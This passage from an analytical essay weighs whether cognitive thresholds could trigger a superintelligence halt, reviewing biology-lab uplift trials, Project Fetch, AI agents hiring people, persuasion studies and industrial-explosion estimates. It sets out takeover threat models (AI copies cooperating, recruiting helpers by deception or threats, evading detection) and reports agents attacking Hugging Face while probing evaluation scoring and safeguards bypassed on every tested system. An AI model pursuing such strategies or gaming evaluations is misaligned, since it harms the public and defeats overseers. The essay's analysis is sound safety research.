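So few people succeeded that this difference means very little. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher rates, about 19% without the models and 40% with them. Experts and superforecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the web group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

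The researchers therefore pooled the results of all five tasks after seeing the data. They estimated that a model makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, though they put the probability of some benefit at about 85%. For the core tasks as a whole, the estimate was 1.32 and the top of the interval was 2.35. Multiplying the web group's 6.6% success rate by these two figures would give about 9% and 16%, so roughly five in six novices would have failed even at the higher rate.

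The models helped more with partial progress. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps within the tasks, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 69% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55% of the web group, and the group with models finished about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance, but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session (80% compared with 63%).

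Part of the difficulty was tacit skill, which people learn through practice and can't fully put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, probably because a video can show a technique rather than just describe it. Physical Intelligence blames the lag in robotics on a similar problem.

However, tacit skill doesn't explain all the failures. Experts had expected cell culture to be hard because it requires tacit skill, but more than half of the people without language models managed it. In another task, the models made cognitive errors, often giving wrong answers to technical questions. People who used them asked for their materials sooner than the web group, but were about equally likely to ask for the right ones. A system good enough to set off a cognitive halt trigger should make far fewer cognitive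 errors, so the trial probably understates how much such a system could help a beginner.

The trial also tested people consulting a model rather than being directed by one. The participants had to work out what to ask, and 40% of those with models never uploaded a photograph of their work. A system directing them could require a photograph after every step and correct mistakes early. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and its stock, and treated the steps as separate tasks. Someone starting with nothing would be less likely to succeed, because they would have to find premises, buy equipment and get every step to work in sequence.

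### Trained staff and automated laboratories

Language models seem to help beginners much more with writing a plan than with carrying it out. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, people without a scientific background who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, a set of step-by-step lab instructions, compared with people who used only the internet. The confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 7.9, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Odds differ from probabilities. If 20% of the internet group wrote a feasible protocol, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 54% of the other group did. The institute, a government body that tests AI systems, also confirmed in a real laboratory that a selection of AI-written protocols were feasible.

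The institute says that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks when they had a language model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. It doesn't give success rates or describe a comparison group, so this is weak evidence against the trial by Hong and colleagues, who found no link between how much people used the models and whether they succeeded at cell culture. Heavier users may do better because they are more determined.

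Novices may be the wrong helpers to study, because an AI with money, or a person using one, could hire a technician who already has the manual skill and needs only a plan and some advice. Models are good at providing both. On the institute's questions about experiments that have gone wrong, human experts scored 44%, and the best models scored almost 90% higher than that, or somewhere above 80%. Trained staff can also notice when a model is wrong, which beginners often can't. Hong and colleagues suggest this may be why their results differ from three demonstrations in 2025 and 2026 in which AI sped up the work of trained researchers.

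Those demonstrations show that AI can make competent people faster. For a halt trigger, the harder question is whether a system could get competent people to achieve something that neither they nor their employer could have planned. A controlled test would give technicians of similar ability the same unfamiliar goal, have a model direct some and an expert scientist direct the others, and compare the results. Neither Hong and colleagues nor the institute ran such a test.

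Automated laboratories would further reduce the need for human hands, because computer-controlled machines would carry out some of the steps. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not apply once developers connect models to such tools, and they advise against treating the results as a worst-case estimate.

Lack of skill severely limited beginners using mid-2025 models, and most of them failed despite eight weeks in a well-stocked laboratory. It does not follow that lack of skill would limit a better model working with trained staff.

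Safety filters, which the trial removed, might limit what ordinary users can get from even a capable model. The institute found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, but filters can at least slow misuse. Bypassing one system's safeguards took an expert more than seven hours, compared with ten minutes for a system released six months earlier.

### Project Fetch and the robot dog

Robots, like people, can carry out physical tasks on a model's instructions. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes a test of how much a language model helps people who know little about robots. In August 2025, Anthropic randomly split eight of its researchers and engineers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four. Each team had one day to get a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. One team could use Anthropic's model Claude, and the other had only the internet and its own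 knowledge.

The teams started with the manufacturer's handheld controller. They then had to connect their own computers to the robot, read its camera and its lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light), and write a program to steer it. Finally, they had to make the robot find and retrieve the ball by itself.

The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both teams finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its robot could eventually find the ball, walk to it and push it around, but not bring it back.

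Claude helped most with connecting to the robot. There are several ways to connect, and some of the advice online is wrong. The team without Claude believed a false claim, gave up on the easiest method and was still stuck at lunchtime. The organisers then gave it a hint. Once connected, this team wrote its steering program faster than the team with Claude did, though the program was harder to use. The team without Claude also worked out more quickly how to track the robot's position. The team with Claude wrote about nine times as much code, some of it for side projects.

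With only two teams and one day, the experiment can't give a precise estimate of Claude's benefit. The hint made the gap between the teams look smaller. But the participants used Claude every day at work, so doing without it may have slowed the other team more than it would slow people who had never relied on it.

A person can pass on a mistake to a machine. In one accident, the team with Claude told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser caught the robot before it hit anyone. Anthropic attributes the error to the people, but a model that couldn't see the room could easily have made it too.

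Before the 2025 experiment, Anthropic checked whether Claude Opus 4.1 could do the tasks alone, but the model got stuck connecting to the robot. In *Project Fetch*, a follow-up from June, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated the programming tasks with the newer Claude Opus 4.7 in place of the human programmers. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt, and approved commands and the move to each new task, while the model did everything else.

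| | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Claude Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the four tasks both teams finished | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
| Time for all five tasks compared | Did not finish | 264 minutes | 12 minutes 7 seconds |
| Lines of code | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |

The model's times were similar across three trials. Ilie and colleagues say that Claude improved without any special effort to train it for robotics, which weakens the case for treating robotics as separate from cognitive progress. For an existing robot with a programming interface, much of the difficulty was learning how the hardware worked and writing software for it, and general models got better at both.

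Opus 4.7 still failed to fetch the beach ball. It could move the robot behind the ball and knock it roughly towards the starting point, but with poor control. People using the handheld controller could nudge the ball gently, see it drift, and adjust the next push. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that fetched the ball autonomously, so the robot was physically capable of the task. The remaining difficulty fits Moravec's paradox well, since the model programmed far faster than people but was worse at pushing the ball.

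### How much faster the whole job gets

A model that does its part of a job in minutes may still have to wait for people and machines. Suppose that physical work takes up a share *f* of a project's time and gets no faster, while a model does everything else *k* times as fast. The whole project then goes 1/(*f* + (1 − *f*)/*k*) times as fast. In the follow-up to Project Fetch, *k* was about 19 compared with the team that had Claude. If physical work takes half of the time, that speed-up makes the whole project only 1.9 times as fast. If it takes 90%, the project goes 1.1 times as fast. Even with an infinitely fast model, these figures would be only 2 and about 1.1.

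This may be why the laboratory trial and Project Fetch look so different. Connecting to a robot is mostly reading and coding, so a better model can cut the time from hours to minutes. Cells take days to grow no matter who gives the instructions, and a failed attempt means waiting those days again. A better model can still reduce the number of failures, as the earlier successes in cell culture suggest.

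The speed of people and robots therefore does limit what a model can do through them, but it limits each attempt more than the total amount of work. A system that could direct a thousand people at once might finish a thousand separate jobs in the time that one takes. None of these experiments involved coordinating labour on anything like the scale that an AI-led industrial expansion would require.

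### AI agents as employers

Anthropic also had Claude run a small shop in its office, in an experiment called Project Vend. Claude managed the business and relied on people for physical tasks. This is a real example of people acting on a model's instructions, but people at an AI company are unusually likely to go along with them.

RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people for physical errands and online tasks, opened in February 2026. According to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*, early listings included $100 for holding up a sign that said an AI had paid for it, and a request to collect a package from a post office. The Decoder thought the site was probably a gimmick. By its own count, RentAHuman now has more than 787,000 profiles, though having a profile doesn't mean a person is ready to work.

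Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected 303 job listings on 20 February. About a third (99) were posted through channels meant for software instead of the ordinary web page. This doesn't prove that an AI decided to post them, since a person can use the same channels. The most suggestive cases were an account named after a coding assistant, which posted parts of a larger job, and an agent called "Clawdia" that requested an urgent delivery. Mehta and Deshkumar could not rule out that a person was behind either one.

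By 31 May, the site's own labels attributed a smaller share of listings to agents or bots. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 listings that asked someone to do a task, all but one of them from RentAHuman. About half required physical action. Only 72 were labelled as coming from agents or bots, and these came from 20 account names. The results don't establish a decline, because the two studies identified agents differently and the labels are unreliable. In the February data, the site labelled almost every poster "human", including all those that used the software channels.

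Workers seem plentiful. The 303 listings in February had attracted 50,953 applications, with a median of 29 per listing, and the median payment was $25. It is much less clear that agents got anything done. In February, 37 listings were marked as completed, but 35 of them had no record of a worker filling a place. More than half of the 779 listings in May were already cancelled. YeckehZaare also searched two rival markets and found one listing on one and none on the other.

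A reporter's experience fits these numbers. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* recounts how Reece Rogers of WIRED offered himself on RentAHuman for $5 an hour and earned nothing in two days. No agent approached him, so he started applying for tasks himself. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic's office for a start-up. When he hesitated, it put him off by sending him ten messages in 24 hours and an email.

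People seem willing enough to run small, harmless errands for AI agents. The weak point in early 2026 was the agents themselves, since few had a serious job to offer or managed to see one through. An agent also needs money to pay people. The UK AI Security Institute found that leading models in 2025 were already fairly good at simplified tasks that involved obtaining money and computing power, though it cautions that success in these tests doesn't guarantee success in the real world.

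A marketplace can partly avoid the question of whether people are willing to do something harmful. Workers on RentAHuman see a description of their own task and have no reliable way to tell who is hiring them or why, so someone who would refuse to help with a crime might still photograph a building or collect a parcel for one. Mehta and Deshkumar found listings for help with account fraud, impersonation and scouting locations. These listings show that someone tried to buy such help, but not that anyone provided it.

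### Persuasion as a substitute for pay

If money isn't enough, a system might try to talk people into helping. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation about it.

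The human opponents included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win cash prizes of up to £1,000. Compared with a neutral chat, the debaters moved people's ratings by 8.3 points, while AI moved them by about 14. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This raised their effect only to 9.7 points, and the improvement could be due to chance.

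The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers restricted the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its advantage might shrink in a phone call or a meeting, where nobody can take in several hundred words at once, though the experiments tested only text.

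In the fourth experiment, which measured action, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to AI or to a professional fundraiser. Compared with a neutral conversation, the fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. Much of the difference came from larger gifts, since the share of people who gave anything was only six percentage points higher with the AI.

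Giving part of an unexpected pound to a cause that most people approve of is a very small sacrifice. It is weak evidence that AI could persuade someone to spend a week on a tedious job, let alone risk prison. The participants had also signed up for paid studies, and the political conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A stranger who receives a message from an AI can ignore it, as Rogers eventually did.

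The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An effect on new donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. An AI that needed help for a year would have to keep persuading people or pay them.

People in the experiments were also almost completely unable to tell which persuaders were giving them false information. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and people's suspicion that the persuader had lied was only 0.05. This result may matter more for willingness than the size of the donations, because a helper who believes a false account of a job's purpose has no reason to refuse it. Persuasion might therefore work by hiding the purpose of a task, without making anyone willing to do harm.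 None of the experiments tested this, and researchers could do so only with a harmless task and a carefully limited deception.

The law might make people more careful. One of the British proposals on superintelligence, for example, includes a rule for people who carry out a system's directions. But a legal duty affects only people who know or suspect they are working for such a system, and they would not have learned this from RentAHuman's labels.

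### Getting caught

There is less evidence about detection than about the other limits. In the laboratory trial and Project Fetch, everyone knew that an AI might be involved and nobody was trying to stop it. To learn how well a system could avoid detection, researchers would need to test it against someone trying to detect it.

Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules for screening listings by their wording. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 listings, with one false alarm. This result probably overstates the rules' accuracy, because the researchers wrote them after labelling the same listings by hand. Screening by wording would also miss a harmless-looking errand that is part of a harmful plan. A platform could detect such an errand only by connecting several listings, and a careful employer would spread the listings across platforms or hire an ordinary courier company.

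Remote employers leave traces because they have to check that the work was done. Among the 779 listings YeckehZaare examined, 37% asked for a photograph and 31% asked for something that identified the worker. This evidence helps an AI supervise people it can't see, but it could also help investigators find out who did what. Payments leave records too, and banks and messaging services may ask users to prove who they are. Hackenburg and colleagues expect such checks to become stricter as AI becomes more capable.

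The four limits also affect one another. If each helper has a small chance of success, a system needs many of them, and each one may become suspicious and report the job. Suppose that helpers act independently, and that each has a probability *p* of succeeding and a 5% chance of reporting. With *n* helpers, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance that nobody reports is 0.95^*n*. The values of *p* in the table are invented.

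| Chance that one helper succeeds | Helpers needed for a 90% chance of success | Chance that nobody reports |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 10% |
| 20% | 11 | 57% |
| 50% | 4 | 81% |

A secret project would almost certainly be discovered if its helpers were as unlikely to succeed as the novices in the laboratory trial, but probably not if they were competent. Real helpers are not independent, since bad instructions could make all of them fail together and one report could expose everybody. But the table shows why better instructions or more skilled staff could make detection less likely, even if the authorities watched as closely as before.

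The system may also not need secrecy. A company can openly use AI to direct its employees, with contracts and ordinary wages, and nobody has reason to report it. Detection would protect people only if someone could recognise that an apparently normal business was doing something dangerous, and none of these studies tested whether anyone could.

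## Whether an AI without a body could gain power: the industrial explosion scenario

A scenario in which AI transforms physical industry also starts with a company openly using AI to direct its staff. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, describe how AI that can do cognitive work might first make human workers far more productive, then run robots that build more robots, and eventually build things with atomic-scale machines. They call this an explosion because each generation of machines would help make the next, so growth could keep getting faster. They work at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, and describe the piece as a rough note in which they have less confidence than usual.

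They expect this growth to start after AI has begun to improve itself rapidly, and to be slower than that improvement. Developers can run millions of copies of a capable AI once they have trained it, but a company that had designed a perfect humanoid robot would need years to build millions. They also estimate that the efficiency of robot technology doubles every one to four years, compared with a year or less for AI algorithms.

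As they note, many of the ways AI could take over involve controlling new physical infrastructure. The faster that infrastructure grows, the sooner a takeover could happen.

### AI directs human workers

The first stage requires no new robots. Workers would carry phones or other sensors so that AI could watch their work and advise them in real time. AI would also coordinate large projects and redesign how factories operate. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that physical output could rise about tenfold. They multiply a factor of two from bringing ordinary workers closer to the best ones, three from running every firm as well as the top firms, and two from people who lose desk jobs moving into manual work, then round the result down from 12.

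Some evidence supports the first two factors. In studies of mostly manual jobs, workers three standard deviations above the average produced about 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the average worker. Raising a firm's productivity by two standard deviations would multiply its output by 1.7 to 3.7. But multiplying the factors together assumes that they are independent. If the best firms do well partly because they hire the best workers, multiplying counts some of the gain twice. Doubling the number of manual workers would also double output only if they all had enough tools and machines. Tenfold therefore looks more like an upper limit than a best guess. The trial with novices in a laboratory gives little reason to expect gains close to that, though it used much weaker models.

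The gain would also happen only once, since people can work only so efficiently. For a halt trigger, it may matter more that AI would increasingly decide what people built and how, even though people would still do the lifting and welding. A trigger that required physical skill would not go off at this stage, however much of the economy AI was running.

### Robots build robots

The second stage begins when robots and other machines can do all physical work, including making more robots. A network of factories would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, and together they could reproduce the whole network, though no single robot would copy itself. Many of the early robots might be humanoid, because people designed most existing equipment for human workers.

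The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how long a doubling would take if AI could control today's machinery as well as people control their own bodies.

One way to estimate how quickly factories could double their physical capital is to compare the value they add in a year with the value of their buildings and equipment. US manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note has "billions", apparently by mistake). If all that output were new capital, the stock would double in 5.4/2.6, or about 2.1 years. AI might run the factories two to four times as productively, which would shorten the doubling time to about a year or less.

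The other method is to calculate how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours and, if well directed, might do twice as much per hour, so its work would be worth about $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000 to make, it pays for itself in five months. The number of robots could not double that fast, because new factories would also be needed, and these normally take a year or two to build. Davidson and Hadshar raise the estimate to between one and two years to allow for this, then lower it to about a year or less because AI would replace the human planners and engineers whose pay is part of the robot's cost.

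Both methods assume robots that can match a good human worker at every physical task, which today's robots are nowhere near doing. They also treat a dollar of any output as a dollar of new machinery, but a shoe factory cannot switch to making machine tools overnight. The estimated time for the first doubling is around a year in the note's main text but a few years in an appendix. As a precedent, Davidson and Hadshar point out that production of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars has doubled about every two years when demand was high. But those industries could draw materials and equipment from a much larger economy, while a robot economy would eventually have to expand its own suppliers at the same rate.

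Growth would speed up as robots became easier to make. If the cost of a robot halved, the same factories could make twice as many, and the growth rate would double. In most of the industries Davidson and Hadshar looked at, costs halved after production had doubled between one and ten times. For robots, they think one to five doublings is likely.

An example shows how much faster robots could replace human labour if their growth accelerated. Suppose there are 100,000 humanoid robots at the start, slightly more than Davidson and Hadshar think companies had ever made by 2025, and that replacing human labour would take a billion, a number invented for the example. That is a 10,000-fold increase, or about 13.3 doublings. If each doubling takes a year, the whole process takes 13.3 years. If instead the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, the first three take a year each, the next three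 six months each, and so on. The first 12 doublings then take 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375 years and the rest take about a month, for a total of 5.7 years.

| Doublings of the robot stock before growth becomes twice as fast | Years to a billion if the first doubling takes one year | Years to a billion if it takes two |
|---|---|---|
| Growth never speeds up | 13.3 | 26.6 |
| 5 | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 11.4 |
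| 1 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

Most of the time passes while there are still few robots. In the 5.7-year case, there are only 800,000 after three years. The date therefore depends much more on how long the first few doublings take than on how fast growth eventually becomes. The example also starts when robots can already do every physical task, so it leaves out the time roboticists need to reach that point.

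### Smaller machines and the speed limit

In the third stage, very small machines would build things from the atomic scale up. Davidson and Hadshar reason that small things are faster to build, just as bacteria reproduce faster than animals. A smaller object has more surface area relative to its mass, so it can take in material more quickly. This stage is much more speculative than the others because nobody has made a general-purpose machine of this kind.

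They base their estimate of the fastest possible doubling time on animals with brains, since a useful replicator would have to do more than copy itself. Fruit fly populations can double in days under ideal conditions, and rat populations in about six weeks. They conclude that robot populations could eventually double in days or weeks. In the January 2026 podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill again discuss weekly doubling times and the limits natural resources might set.

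A second calculation estimates how fast growth could become before robots reached the Earth's physical limits. Five per cent of the sunlight reaching the planet could power about 100 trillion humanoid robots at 100 watts each, a billion times the number that existed. If every thousandfold increase in production cut the doubling time by a factor of ten, the doubling time would fall from a year to a few hours before robots reached that limit. The calculation extends trends from ordinary industries across nine orders of magnitude, and Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that a single kind of equipment that improved more slowly could hold back everything else. The comparison with rats is also generous, because robots, unlike rats, need chip factories to reproduce.

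### AI that improves AI

AI could also become much more capable without any of this physical growth. Forethought's researchers distinguish three types of intelligence explosion. In a software intelligence explosion, AI improves the algorithms behind AI using existing chips. In the second type, it also improves chip technology, and in the third, called "full-stack", it also automates chip production. Only the software type can run entirely inside a data centre. A better chip design has no effect until a factory makes the chip, and building many more chip factories would require much of the same machinery as an industrial explosion.

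Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the software loop could keep accelerating by itself, with no increase in human researchers or computing power. Their condition uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. The loop sustains its own acceleration if three of them multiply to more than 1:

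return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to better algorithms > 1

They estimate the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, and on that scale the last term is about 6.5. The middle term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

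Cunningham and colleagues think the real figure is lower. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. More recently, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point, compounded, and they consider even that very likely too high. They conclude that the loop isn't strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months.

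This conclusion depends heavily on the first term. The threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency covers only pretraining, the first and usually largest phase of training a language model. Another estimate they list puts progress across all of training at tenfold a year. If research effort still tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, which is less than 9%. But research effort has probably grown faster than threefold since coding agents appeared, which would raise the threshold again. By this calculation, a self-sustaining loop is unlikely in 2026, but the margin is small compared with the uncertainty.

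A software loop might also run out of hardware. An appendix to the paper gives an extreme model in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and algorithmic efficiency. With compute fixed at 10 units, raising algorithmic efficiency from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, and further improvements add nothing until someone builds more chips. Local opposition can slow data centre construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American projects that companies cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after residents objected.

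They also distinguish the narrow capabilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The loop in which AI improves algorithms needs only the narrow ones. AI could improve rapidly at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but much more slowly at running a factory.

If robots can ever do all physical work, their number grows exponentially even if the technology never improves, because twice as many robots can build twice as many new ones. Any improvement in the technology makes that growth accelerate. A software feedback loop, by contrast, has to overcome diminishing returns just to keep up its pace, because new algorithmic ideas become harder to find. This may be part of the reason Davidson and MacAskill think the case for recursive self-improvement is stronger in physical industry than in software.

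### The argument that AI could overpower people

Holden Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI would not need any of these explosions to be dangerous. He asks readers to imagine a huge and growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who were trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. People would be right to worry about them, he thinks, and so should worry about a large population of AIs without bodies. His argument goes roughly as follows:

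1. Developers build an AI that can do any work a person could do remotely.
2. The computing power that trained it can run hundreds of millions of copies, which can earn money to pay for more.
3. The copies cooperate with one another against people.
4. They secure servers and property that people cannot easily shut down.
5. From there, they gain enough weapons, robots or control over other people's computers to defeat everyone else.

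If all five premises hold, AI that starts without a body could kill, enslave or confine all of humanity. Karnofsky assumes the third premise in this essay, without defending it, to show what would follow. His conclusion is therefore about what AI could do, and he doesn't estimate how likely it is to try.

The second premise rests on his calculation, which assumes that training the AI takes 10^30 computing operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10^16 seconds, or about 317 million years of work, so the computing power used for training could run roughly 300 million copies for a year. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population. His figure for running a copy is a tenth of the central estimate in the forecast he took it from. Using the central estimate for running but keeping his training figure would give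 about 30 million copies. He notes that using the central estimates for both would give a larger population, but further in the future.

The size of such a population may overstate its strength, because copies of one model are likely to share the same weaknesses. A method that detected or disabled one copy might work on all of them. The AIs also start with no way to act physically, and the fourth and fifth premises depend on their gaining one. Karnofsky suggests that they could recruit people through payment, deception, threats or promises of good treatment later, and that these people could rent property and servers in their own names. He accepts that this part is speculative. The AI agents that tried to hire people in early 2026 were mostly bad at it, but they were far less capable than the AI he has in mind.

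Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI defend a stronger version in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They assume superintelligence and argue that people would lose to it even though nobody can say in advance how, just as a person playing a top chess program can be sure of losing without being able to predict its moves. This version doesn't depend on hundreds of millions of copies, but it does depend on AI far beyond human ability, so the finding by Cunningham and colleagues that the software loop isn't yet self-sustaining counts more against it. The chess comparison also leaves out physical limits, because a chess program can move as soon as its turn comes and doesn't have to wait for anyone to build its pieces.

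Events in 2026 showed that AI can do real harm through networks alone. OpenAI's technical report says that a group of the company's agents probably attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in July. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, Anadolu Agency reported. METR, which investigated the attack on Hugging Face, concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the evaluation was scoring them, so the attack is poor evidence that AI will try to seize power. It is better evidence about how quickly developers detect such attacks, because OpenAI took about a week after the attack ended to find that its own agents were probably responsible.

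### Dependence on human hands

One objection to the takeover argument is that AI would still depend on the people it had defeated. Chips wear out, and making new ones takes specialised factories with long supply chains. Power stations need fuel and maintenance, and somebody has to replace the cooling pumps in a data centre. If people died or stopped working before robots could do all of this, the AI would soon stop working too. By the calculation above, that dependence could last from two to more than 20 years *after* robots became able to do every physical task.

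The objection is right about the hardware, but AI could gain control long before it could do without people. Governments and companies have always held power over people whose labour they depend on. An AI in control of a company or a state could pay the engineers who maintain its power supply, threaten them, or keep them from learning whom they work for. In the first stage of the industrial explosion, AI would already be directing their work. It could also cooperate for years while other people built the robots that would make the engineers unnecessary. Karnofsky expects most of the growth in AI's numbers and influence to happen this way, because it is profitable.

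An AI's dependence on human workers gives people some leverage, because they could refuse to work. A small group at an important chip factory or power company might be enough. But they would have to realise what was happening and act together, even though refusing could also cut off power to homes and hospitals. The longer an AI needed the cooperation of millions of people, the more chances they would have to find out. Slow progress in robotics is therefore a protection, but only if people notice in time and are willing to refuse.

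An AI's dependence on people to keep it running offers no protection if whoever is causing the harm doesn't care whether the AI survives. A person who used AI to start a pandemic would not care whether the data centre still had power a year later, and an AI pursuing a short-term goal might not plan that far ahead.

The difference between controlling people and replacing them matters for a halt trigger. A test of physical skill gives some indication of how close AI is to managing without human workers, but almost none of whether AI could take control while it still needs them. That depends much more on planning, persuasion and access to money and computers.

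### Physical experiments and slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think all these scenarios overestimate how quickly the world changes. In AI as Normal Technology, they argue that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, and that a more capable model affects society only after a long series of steps. Companies have to turn the model into products, users have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Each step limits how fast AI can change society. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect recursive self-improvement to lead to superintelligence, because an AI can't remove bottlenecks outside itself by improving its own design.

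Narayanan and Kapoor have good examples of slow adoption. Self-driving cars took decades, partly because developers had to discover unusual situations on real roads. Prospect reports that they have also studied hospital systems that predict conditions such as sepsis, which often failed in real use. American air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan cites an estimate that 40% of US adults use generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. He argues that AI has now learned most of what it can from the internet and has to learn by doing, so slow adoption also slows innovation.

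Davidson and Hadshar partly agree. They expect some kinds of technological progress to speed up only after the industrial explosion has begun, because researchers will need new physical infrastructure for their experiments. But slow adoption is a serious problem for their first stage, in which AI quickly reorganises the work of whole industries. Millions of workers would have to accept constant monitoring and follow an AI's instructions, and firms that have barely changed how they use software would have to rebuild their operations around AI. Davidson and Hadshar say regulation and human adaptability could slow this stage, but they don't estimate by how much.

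The case for slow change is weaker as a reply to Karnofsky. An AI that needs a few rented servers and a few hundred paid helpers doesn't have to wait for hospitals or air traffic controllers to adopt anything. Narayanan and Kapoor do predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, recruiting helpers for a takeover would be much harder. In their persuasion experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people for too little sacrifice to test this prediction. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues more broadly that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but that this doesn't show AI will continue to behave like past technologies.

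Narayanan and Kapoor's framework also affects where safeguards should go. If harm arises only at deployment, governments can worry less about how capable a model is and concentrate on what people connect it to. The 2026 incidents are hard to reconcile with this view because they happened during tests, which developers run to decide whether and how to deploy a model. A rule that covered only deployed systems would have applied too late to prevent them.

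## Proposed international halts that use a cognitive threshold

Some campaigners and researchers want rules that apply long before deployment and stop developers from building superintelligence. The best-known proposals include a 2025 public statement, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre and two draft agreements from MIRI. All of them use mainly cognitive ability to define the systems they would stop, so a halt could begin before anyone had built a capable robot. But the definitions differ enough that a system could count as superintelligence under one and not another.

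### The wording of the definitions

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, organised the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it "safely and controllably". The definition of superintelligence is in a separate introductory paragraph, which describes the goal of leading AI companies as building systems that "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

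The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), sets a lower standard, defining superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at "most cognitive tasks". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), published on launch day, 22 October, describes it as AI "vastly more capable than humans" and doesn't mention cognitive tasks.

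In the earlier example of a treaty with 14 cognitive domains, "most" requires a system to master eight of them and "essentially all" requires all 14. People who signed the same sentence may have had very different thresholds in mind. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories. One of them was Steve Wozniak, who proposed the coffee test, which a system without a body could not attempt.

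This looseness matters less in a public appeal than it would in a treaty. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also signed, said the proposal was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. The two conditions determine when a prohibition would end, but not how anyone would decide that a company had started to develop superintelligence.

Aguirre, the institute's executive director, wrote *Keep the Future Human* (2025) in a personal capacity. The essay argues for stopping at an earlier point, which he calls "full" AGI. A system reaches it when it can do essentially all human cognitive tasks at least as well as top experts, and can learn new skills and transfer them to new fields. Aguirre adds a remote-work test, that the system could do any job people do mostly "by computer or over the phone".

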